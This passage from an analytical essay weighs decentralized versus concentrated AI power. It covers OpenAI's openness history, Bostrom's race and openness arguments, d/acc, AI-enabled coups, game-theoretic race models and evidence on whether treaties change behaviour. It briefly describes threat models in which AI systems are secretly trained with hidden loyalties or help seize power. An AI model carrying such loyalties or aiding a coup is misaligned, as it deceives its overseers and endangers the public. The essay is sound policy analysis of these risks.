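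There is little direct evidence on whether expected wealth makes rivals cooperate, and most of it suggests the opposite. *Liberty by Design* attributes the race to build AI to the size of the prize, with companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars because the winner could capture trillions. In Gan's model, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated labs when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% of it when that risk is 25%. These shares depend on the order of the calculation, and averaging over both orders reduces them to 65% and 44%. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the model's labs race at an assumed speed, so the result shows how strongly the prize would have to attract labs to produce that speed, without showing that it attracts real labs that strongly.

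Drexler could answer that companies and governments are racing because they haven't yet understood how much everyone could gain. But they may understand this and expect the winner to keep nearly all of it. In the example above, a state that expected to receive one two-thousandth of the thousandfold total would be no richer than it is now, so it would lose nothing if a war prevented the expansion. The prospect of abundance would restrain such a state only if its rival promised it a substantial share and it had some way to enforce the promise.

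## Decentralization: what ten years of AI development show

If one government or company controls the AI economy, everyone else depends on its promise to share. Many people conclude that nobody should have that much control. They reason that good futures have no tyrant, so we should spread AI as widely as possible.

Most people consider the absence of a tyrant part of a good future, so it is worth having for its own sake. Spreading AI is one proposed way to get it. But a world can lack a tyrant because many groups own powerful AI and keep one another in check, because a single world government answers to its voters, or because an accident has killed everyone. Advocates of spreading AI have to show that it would make the groups check one another without making such an accident more likely.

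### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founding statement called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and the press release in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) both have this wording. The copy now on the company's site (OpenAI, 2015) ends with "as possible" and omits "safely".

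Musk and Altman, who chaired the organization together, explained their reasoning in an interview that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted a few days later. Musk thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman argued that most people are good and together restrain the occasional villain, and that many AIs could do the same. If a single AI were far more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it when it went wrong. Musk and Altman were making a claim about cause and effect, not just listing a feature of good futures, though the claim could still be false.

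Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, thought that making AI open to everyone was probably a mistake. In his example, people in 1920 fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent one that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine and send instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but somebody soon builds the bomb incorrectly and blows up half the planet.

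Alexander described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Careless work is faster, so Dr. Good can win only by having better researchers. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing, and the most careless person then sets the pace for everybody.

He accepted that openness would help if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because there would then be many AIs of similar ability and it would matter a great deal who owned them. If AI instead went from useful to superhuman within weeks, nobody would have it for long. And if nobody could control it, distributing it would give people only the appearance of power.

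Progress has been slower than in the sudden takeoff that worried Alexander most. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. AI did help to prove that hypothesis in November 2026, almost eleven years after he wrote. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes AI as having gone from chatbots to that proof in two years. That is very fast, but several companies have still had time to stay close together. A sudden jump could still come later, and people still disagree about how hard control will be.

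Alexander was less convincing about concentrated power. He expected the US government to break up or regulate any company that grew too strong, but he said little about what would restrain a government that itself had the AI.

Some of OpenAI's founders soon accepted part of his argument. Willison (2024) reproduces an email in which Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing the science helped recruitment in the meantime. An early mission page, from when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, also promised to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence, not the technology itself. People can receive those benefits while one company controls the technology, but they then depend on that company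 to keep sharing them.

### Which kinds of openness help

In the 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the control problem, his name for alignment, from the political problem of how to get the people who have AI to use it for the common good. Openness about code makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize AI, which helps with the political problem. But it also narrows the gaps between competitors, which makes the control problem harder.

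Suppose a developer needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of a system is finished. With a year's lead, it can take the six months and still be first. If ten rivals have the same code, at least one of them may go ahead without controls. The same problem arises if controls make a system a hundred times slower, because only a developer with a large lead can accept that slowdown and stay ahead.

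Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep a dangerous one in check. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Openness might even weaken that check, because developers who build on the same code may all end up with the same flaw.

His conclusions differ according to what a developer shares:

| What the developer shares | Likely effect, according to Bostrom |
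|---|---|
| Safety methods | Good, provided that little else leaks out with them |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, since rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to rush |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since society can prepare better but rivals may race harder |
| Science and source code | Good in the short term, but dangerous near the end if it removes a careful leader's chance to slow down |

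The last row suggests that a developer should start open and close later, which was Sutskever's plan. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today is not a credible promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

Others thought that OpenAI was already doing harm. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that having OpenAI as a close competitor made Google's DeepMind more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. This applies Bostrom's mechanism to two real companies, though nobody can observe how DeepMind would have behaved alone.

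### How many actors it takes to do the damage

Adding actors makes some disasters more likely and others less likely. Suppose several actors hold equally powerful AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of trying to do something terrible. If one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, each additional actor increases the risk. But if seizing power takes a majority acting together, each additional pair of actors reduces the risk.

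| Number of actors | One is enough | A majority is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 37% | 0.003% |

The 5% is made up, and real actors are not independent. If they all ran copies of one system and the danger came from a flaw in that system, both columns would stay at 5% however many actors there were. Competition could also raise the 5% by rewarding actors that take risks.

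People who fear extinction tend to focus on the middle column, and people who fear dictatorship on the right-hand one. Both groups can be right about the disaster they fear, so the argument depends on which disaster is likelier at a given time and how much the risk of each could be reduced.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made them at home, cities might not have survived. Bostrom argued that a world with such a technology would need far more effective policing and global governance to be stable. He did not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he recognized that the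 institutions needed to guard against one could themselves become oppressive.

### Defensive accelerationism

To try to avoid both disasters, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). This means speeding up technologies that protect better than they attack and that don't require a central authority, such as air filters, secure software and vaccines that any modern hospital can make from published instructions.

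In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have air filters. Within a day of scientists sequencing the virus, people can update pocket testers to detect it in a breath. About 60% of people wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. With the filters, this is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case, so the outbreak shrinks. This doesn't require a government to order a lockdown or people to trust a government that does.

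This answers the charge of mistaking a feature for a strategy much better than a bare call for decentralization does, because it explains how the intervention would help. Decentralization alone moves the world from the top row of the table to the bottom row, where the risk is 37%. Defensive technology aims to lower that risk. If it stopped 90% of attempts, the risk with nine actors would be about 4%, and seizing power would still require a majority of them to cooperate.

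Buterin makes the same criticism of people who want decentralized AI but don't care about defence. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone may eventually offer protection and stay in charge permanently, which would end decentralization. So he treats easy defence as a cause of lasting decentralization, and thinks distributing power isn't enough to make it last.

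The proposal depends on people being able to tell which technologies favour defence. An air filter is easy to classify because it is hard to hurt anyone with one. A system that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because a company can use it to repair its programs and a criminal can use it to break into them. Whether it protects people depends on who gets it first and how quickly everyone installs the repairs.

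The other difficulty is time. Critics told Buterin that his plan might work over half a century, but that superintelligence could be only about six years away. He called this the most compelling objection he had received. In response, he proposed legal liability, including for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, so that they would have a reason to secure it. If that was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop unless three international bodies approved them every week, and no one could authorize one device without authorizing them all.

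The second response moves some way towards central control, because a small number of institutions could halt most of the world's AI. Three bodies are harder to capture than one, though, and the switch would not affect consumer laptops. Buterin apparently accepts that when time is short, distributed defence also needs a central way to slow or stop AI.

### Losing influence without a tyrant

Spreading AI among many actors might prevent a dictatorship and still leave most people powerless. The intelligence curse is one way this could happen, since states and companies that no longer need people can neglect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the same incentive operates in culture, and that losses in one area spread to others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that protect people less.

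Nobody has to intend this result, because companies whose rivals replace people with AI are under pressure to do the same. Dividing the economy among a thousand owners instead of ten doesn't remove this pressure and may increase it.

The argument is weaker if AI systems are aligned with the people who use them. A voter with a trustworthy AI adviser would hear about the danger early and could support laws against it while elections still mattered. But voters who saw the danger might still be unable to stop it, because people would have to act together, and each company and state would still want the others to hold back first. Preventing it would depend more on agreement among the actors than on how many there were.

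### The case that concentration is the greater danger

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue for the opposite worry. They describe three ways AI could let someone seize power without relying on soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. Leaders could openly build AI workforces loyal only to them, someone could secretly train systems that others rely on to have a hidden loyalty, or a small group could have exclusive access to the systems best at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The paper fills the gap in Alexander's 2015 essay, because a head of government is one of the people best placed to attempt such a coup.

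The remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* include rules against AI systems helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several institutions that can check one another. They spread the power to oversee AI and to refuse its use without requiring that everyone have the most powerful models, including any that could design a virus. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes another limited measure, which is to build products that work with a dominant company's platform without its permission, so that customers can leave more easily.

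The dispute returned in November 2026, when Alexander and Buterin argued about what safety-minded companies should do if nobody agrees to slow down. Alexander wants to keep open an option called Plan C. As Buterin describes it, careful companies race to build as large a lead as they can, pause when AI becomes truly dangerous, make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before careless rivals catch up. Bostrom's point about the six months explains the plan's appeal, since only a developer with a lead can pause without falling behind.

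Buterin objects that anyone who believes they are the good side can reason this way, including people who openly want to dominate. He borrows Alexander's distinction between logical debate, which works better for people who are right, and violence, which works equally well for everybody. Buterin thinks a lead in AI is like violence in this respect. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

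In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. A month later, in *AI #197* (2026), he wrote that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. These views are consistent, because a lead may be useful to the world even if racing for it was wrong.

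Plan C also requires the leader to pause at the right moment and give up its advantage afterwards. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin instead favours stronger defences across society, split model weights and wider access to open models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them all can run it. If several institutions each held a part, none could run the model alone.

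### What the industry's record can show

OpenAI's history is the best-known test of a founding promise to decentralize. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money for computing power, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In 2020 it sold access to its GPT-3 model without releasing the weights. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit held about 26% of it and kept the right to appoint its board.

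These events show that the founding statement did not bind OpenAI once it needed billions of dollars for computers. They can't show that commercial pressure alone made it less open, since Sutskever had recommended at the start that it become less open. They also can't show whether OpenAI made power over AI more concentrated. Several of its former employees founded Anthropic, so there are more leading companies than there might have been. Without OpenAI, DeepMind might have kept a long lead and used it carefully or badly, or lost it to some other start-up.

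Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have spread far more widely than the leading closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind the best models on average. At the end of 2026, the strongest open models come from Chinese laboratories and are still some months behind. So keeping the best models closed has delayed the spread of their abilities but not prevented it. It is hard to say how much of the catching up is due to openness, because laboratories also learn from published papers, hire one another's staff and train on the outputs of rival models.

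The gap in ability between laboratories can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If models improve twice as fast, a laboratory three months behind is behind by twice as much progress.

Advocates sometimes point out that open-weight models have not caused a catastrophe. This is some evidence that the models released so far were safe enough to release. It is very little evidence about a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because we would expect less capable models to have a safe record whether or not more capable ones would be dangerous.

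Computing power has become more concentrated even as models have spread. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the AI supercomputer performance in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's AI computers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

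Bostrom predicted that hardware would matter more once everyone had the same algorithms. Somebody with a million chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of a free model as somebody with a thousand chips. Releasing the weights therefore lets many people use AI but leaves most of the power with whoever owns the most chips. The figures don't show that openness caused the concentration, since companies would have wanted enormous computers anyway to train better models.

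Training costs, by contrast, favor decentralization. Buterin notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported spending only about $6 million on training its V3 model, which was among the best available when it appeared. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but it suggests that each level of ability becomes cheap to reproduce soon after somebody first achieves it. A few developers could then control the most powerful AI while slightly weaker systems are widespread. The world would risk both a coup by the leading developers and a catastrophe caused by anyone else.

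### Before, during and after superintelligence

The effects of wide access to AI probably change as AI improves. While models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, wide access lets outside researchers find flaws, helps people build defences and keeps any one company from becoming indispensable. Bostrom thought early openness about science might do little harm, because most of what developers publish would have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous. But a developer can release a closed model later but can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Even someone who generally favours openness therefore has reason for caution as models approach a dangerous level.

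A careful leader would most need time while AI is becoming superhuman, which is also when a coup would be easiest. Having a few developers and many independent overseers would address both concerns better than full openness or an unsupervised leader. Legislatures, courts, outside auditors and foreign governments could each have enough access to detect misuse, and some could have the power to stop it, without any of them publishing the weights.

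An even spread at the start of this period might not last until the end. Buterin explained why in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But if more capable systems also improve faster in percentage terms, the gap widens. For example, if each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability, then by the time the follower is 10 times as capable as it was, the leader is 100 times as capable as it was and 11 times as capable as the follower. A single breakthrough could have the same effect at once if the leader finds it first.

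After superintelligence arrives, distributing it widely would be much safer if the systems did what their owners intended and defence was easier than attack. In that world, decentralization would largely be a result of having solved other problems, though it could also help keep them solved by making a later coup harder. If the systems were misaligned, or if any owner could destroy everyone, distributing them would make things worse.

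Someone who accepts concentrated power during the transition therefore needs a way to make whoever holds that power share it afterwards. A written promise is unlikely to be enough, since OpenAI's founders made one in 2015 and the company still ended up keeping its most capable models closed. Other institutions would need to keep control of something the holder could not do without, such as its chips or electricity, until the holder had shared its power.

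## Global coordination: race models and studies of whether treaties change behaviour

Institutions could withhold chips or electricity from an AI company until it shares its power, but they would have to agree on when to do so. Rival states also need an agreement before any of them can slow down without falling behind. Many people therefore assume that in a world that has survived superintelligence, the leading states coordinated, and they conclude that we should pursue global coordination now.

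This argument is initially stronger than the one for merging, because we can easily explain how an agreement to be careful would make people safer. But something else could cause both coordination and survival. If alignment takes little effort, states will lose little by requiring it, so they will readily sign an agreement. They would probably have survived without one. A frightening accident could also push states into an agreement while making companies more careful on their own.

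Coordination is also an outcome that no government can produce alone, but a government can make it more likely. It can develop ways to verify what others are doing, such as inspecting data centres. It can also share warnings when its own systems behave dangerously, help to punish states that break an agreement, or make side payments to states that would lose by joining. Any of these could be a strategy if it changes what other states do.

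### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

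A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs. If there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is more than 1.

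Suppose there are two teams and e and μ are both 1. Each team sets its safety at 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, but there would be no disaster and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. An agreement would therefore benefit both teams even though they are bitter enemies.

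Each team would also be tempted to cheat. If one kept its safety at 1, the other would do best by cutting its own to about 0.82. The cheating team would win two races in three, raising its payoff from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowering the honest team's to 0.33. The honest team would now do best by cutting its safety to about 0.70, and they would go on undercutting each other until both reached 0.5. A penalty slightly larger than 0.044 would remove the incentive to make the first cut. That is less than a tenth of what each team gets from the agreement, so a modest penalty would work if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught one in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

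The table shows the chance of disaster in other cases, with μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity or the number of teams makes the race safer in these cases. When μ is larger and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams sometimes make the race safer, because only weak teams then cut corners and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

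In every row of the table, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners on safety if another team is close behind. Governments that reveal their AI capabilities to build trust could therefore make a race more dangerous if they haven't yet agreed on limits. Inspectors could reduce this danger if they confirmed that a developer takes the agreed precautions but didn't publish what its systems can do.

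These figures depend on the assumption that precautions always slow a team down, but some safety research makes AI more useful and helps to sell it. Every team in the model also knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, whereas real developers disagree about the danger. The model leaves out that a warning backed by evidence might persuade a careless developer to slow down.

### What one team can do alone

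Within the model, an agreement does cause safety, but the calculation changes both teams' behaviour at once, which neither team can do alone. If one team in the two-team example adopts complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the risk falls only from 50% to 44%, and the careful team's payoff halves from 0.25 to 0.125.

The result is much better if the rival sees the change and believes it will last. The rival then does best by being more careful too, raising its safety to 0.82. The risk falls to 12%, and the careful team's payoff rises to 0.33. In this example, a team can make the race safer by binding itself, as long as its rival can check that it has done so. With more teams, one team's restraint would have less effect, because the others would still be racing one another.

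Real states usually try to bind themselves by signing treaties. A treaty would have the effect of the agreement in the model only if it changed what states do, and political scientists have studied whether treaties do this.

### Whether signing a treaty changes a state

States generally comply with the treaties they sign. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) reports that the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this is weaker evidence that treaties change behaviour than it seems. A state's decision to sign depends partly on whether it will want to comply, and a state that promises only what it already planned to do will have a perfect compliance record. Downs and his colleagues called an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they otherwise would, and high compliance may just mean that most agreements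 are shallow.

Researchers have tested whether treaties change behaviour by studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as imports. Countries choose whether to accept it, and the IMF doesn't directly reward those that do or punish those that don't. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the promise from other influences.

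Beth Simmons published the original study in 2000, using yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of their yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. After adjusting for economic conditions and other measured differences, Simmons found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

Von Stein objected that much of the change came before countries signed. Starting about four years before signing, the share of signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Von Stein likened the problem to letting people choose whether to take a drug and then comparing the health of those who did with those who didn't.

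Some factors that influence both signing and compliance are hard to measure, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policies. Von Stein used a statistical model to estimate their effect from which countries sign and which restrict payments. For countries in their first year of lifting restrictions, signing still made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely, but the effect had almost disappeared by the second year. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens countries, because joining takes enough effort to deter those that don't intend to comply.

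Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government may sign because it expects to comply, then face an unexpected crisis and avoid imposing restrictions to protect its reputation. They added that governments may have lifted restrictions before signing because they planned to sign, so part of that earlier change could be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this and found it unlikely, since countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards.

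Simmons and Hopkins also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which they argued made its estimates unreliable. Instead, they matched between 42 and 47 of 66 signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in other ways, such as openness to foreign capital. They estimated that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing, though this could have been due to chance, and by 24.2 points in the following year, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 43 points. Unmeasured differences between the matched countries could also have affected these results.

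Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) later reanalysed the data in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, allowing for unmeasured influences with fewer assumptions about their statistical form. They estimated that signing made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely among the countries that signed, and that the effect lasted about ten years. Among countries that didn't sign, it would have made restrictions 10.5 points less likely. They interpret the difference as screening, since non-signatories would have had to change more to comply. Their method needs a factor that affects restrictions only by making countries more likely to sign. They used how many other countries had signed, including those in the same region, but a country might also copy its neighbours' economic policies without signing.

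All four analyses find some effect, but they disagree about its size and how long it lasts. Signatories and non-signatories differed by 50 percentage points before any adjustment, and signing accounts for only about half of that gap, even in the highest estimate. Counting how many members of an AI treaty behaved well would probably overstate the treaty's effect.

A treaty that only screens out states unlikely to comply could still make an AI race safer. In the two-team example, the careful team needed its rival to believe that its restraint would last. If joining a treaty would put a state that meant to cheat at a disadvantage, joining would help convince rivals that a state's restraint would last. A state that refused inspections would also give its rivals useful information, although they might respond by racing harder.

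### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a favourite example of global coordination. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. States signed it in 1987 and at first agreed to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1999. They later agreed to end production in developed countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

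Some countries acted before there was any treaty; the United States, for instance, had already banned CFCs as aerosol propellants. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, examined cuts in the late 1980s to test whether countries were just acting in their own interest. Their theory predicted that, if so, a country's cuts would rise almost linearly with its national income. They found this pattern after adjusting for other influences, including political freedom. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

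This pattern doesn't show that the cuts would have happened without the treaty. Governments negotiating it may have started cutting early because they expected to have to comply. Rich countries might also make the largest cuts under a cooperative agreement, since they can best afford them.

The data are also in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that Murdoch and Sandler had relied on largely estimated emissions figures, which overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the United Nations. The estimation method seemed to have created a link between income and cuts, and the straight-line relationship did not hold when Wagner used the reported figures. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had been responding to the figures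 they used. Their reply may help explain what governments intended, but it doesn't show how much emissions fell.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to estimate how much CFC production there would have been without the Montreal Protocol. They used data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew that CFCs might be harmful but had no binding agreement. Production per person rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 a head in 1986 prices, then fell. They projected this pattern forward and estimated that production of the two main CFCs in 2050 would be 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level. Most of the increase would come from the poorest countries, whose share of production would rise from under 20% to over 75%.

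The projection covers six decades using only 13 years of data, and it assumes that countries would have kept responding to the problem as they had before 1988. Stronger evidence about the ozone layer, or cheap substitutes for CFCs, could have led them to act sooner. Swanson and Mason also compared their projection with what the Protocol required, not with what countries actually produced. But they projected that production would double, while the Protocol required it to end completely, and only a very large error in the projection would account for that difference.

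Both sides may be partly right. Swanson and Mason estimate that the richest countries would have stopped producing CFCs by about 2020 even without the Protocol, so for them it mainly made this happen sooner. Poor countries had to give up much more. The Protocol set up a fund to help them switch, with $240 million in 1991 and another $500 million in 1994. This was far less than they asked for, since South Korea alone put its costs at $1.9 billion, but it gave them a reason to join.

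*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) found that the Montreal Protocol increased scientific research and invention on alternatives to CFCs. A summary of the paper attributes almost all such work to the regime that followed the Protocol. This evidence counts against the common sceptical claim that the Protocol succeeded only because good substitutes were already available. It suggests that the agreement helped make compliance cheap, which then made stricter agreements possible. An observer who saw only how easily states complied at the end might wrongly conclude that the treaty had always been shallow.

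In 2018, scientists discovered that somebody was still emitting CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that other members called for immediate action, China announced new enforcement and inspections, and emissions then fell globally and from eastern China. The timing and location of the fall make it likely that detection and pressure changed behaviour. However, scientists could detect CFC-11 by measuring the air, and there is no equivalent way to detect a training run inside a data centre.

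### Treaties in general

Montreal is famous because it worked, so relying on it alone would be selecting on the dependent variable, as in the studies of fast-growing countries. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, covers a much wider range of treaties. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. They combined the results of the 82 better ones.

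Trade and finance treaties consistently did what their members intended, but other treaties mostly did not. Article VIII therefore belongs to the kind that works best. An AI treaty would probably be more like an arms control treaty, because a state that cheated might gain a military advantage.

Hoffman and his colleagues also found that enforcement was the only design choice that might make the other treaties more effective. This supports the calculation in the two-team example, in which a reliable penalty keeps both teams from cheating. But nobody assigned enforcement to treaties at random, and states may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. In that case, some of the apparent benefit comes from screening. Showing that enforcement itself changed behaviour would require evidence that states tempted to cheat complied when they faced a penalty and cheated in similar circumstances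 when they didn't.

### Agreements on AI

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

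Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety teams long before they signed, so the part of the Accord about safety teams mostly records what they were already doing. Outside auditors could change more, especially at a company that had never let outsiders examine its controls. The best evidence of an effect would be a company delaying or changing a product it had been ready to release because an auditor objected. If the auditors only approve existing plans, the Accord may still have screened for companies willing to accept auditors, but it won't have made those plans safer. The Accord binds only American companies, so by itself it can't reassure the United States about a rival abroad.

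Governments have made less progress with one another. In November 2026, The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reported that states meeting in Geneva had agreed on November 21 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to write a text, and states haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

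So far this commits states only to further talks, and they can take part without changing any weapon. The eventual rules can be judged against those states' military plans. The United States wants a new command for its drone efforts to begin operating by October 2027, DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The rules would have changed the Pentagon's behaviour if they led it to cancel a system it had intended to use. If the final text allowed everything the major military powers already planned, even full compliance would be very little evidence that the rules had changed what states do.

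The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has proposed a much deeper agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the members wouldn't trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how others used them.

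Such an agreement would certainly require new behaviour, since the leading companies are trying to train ever larger models, and this also makes it hard to get anyone to sign. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. A treaty text can't create that will by describing a world that has it, but it can show governments what they would have to agree to and which parts they don't yet know how to verify.

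Some verification research can be done before a treaty. Research on CFC substitutes grew mostly after states had reached an agreement, but states that distrust one another are unlikely to limit AI before they can check compliance. A single government could fund better methods for tracking chips, test those methods in its own data centres and invite a rival's inspectors to try to defeat them. If a state that had rejected limits because it couldn't verify compliance later accepted them, that would be good evidence that the research had helped produce coordination.

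## Planning backwards from a good future: when it is valid

The advice to fund verification research comes from working backwards from a world with a treaty limiting AI. Rival states will limit AI only if they can check on one another, they can check only if somebody has developed methods that work, and a single government can pay for that development now. Working backwards was useful here because each step back led to a cause of what came after it, and a government could take the last step without anyone else's agreement.

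For decades, planners have worked backwards from a picture of a good future. Their reasoning can be valid, even though the argument for merging with AI starts the same way.

### Backcasting and backchaining

Energy planners once predicted how much power people would need by extending past trends. In the 1970s, critics such as Amory Lovins started instead from an energy system people might want, one that didn't depend on fossil fuels or nuclear power, and worked backwards to the present. John Robinson developed this into a method of policy analysis in 1982, according to *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026). He called it backcasting, and in *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) he proposed using it for environmental and development problems over 20 to 100 years.

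A backcaster describes a desirable future, examines the present and then looks for ways to reach that future. Saglietti and colleagues recommend keeping ends and means separate. In an energy project, an end might be to stop emitting carbon from fossil fuels, and one means would be to switch from oil to biofuels. A planner who includes biofuels in the picture of the good future has chosen a means without comparing it with any other. People who include brain implants in their picture of a good AI future have done the same.

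Backcasting can still produce wishful thinking or a plan that doesn't specify who should carry it out. Saglietti and colleagues discuss both problems, but their review of 118 publications compares approaches and doesn't measure whether the people who used backcasting reached the futures they wanted.

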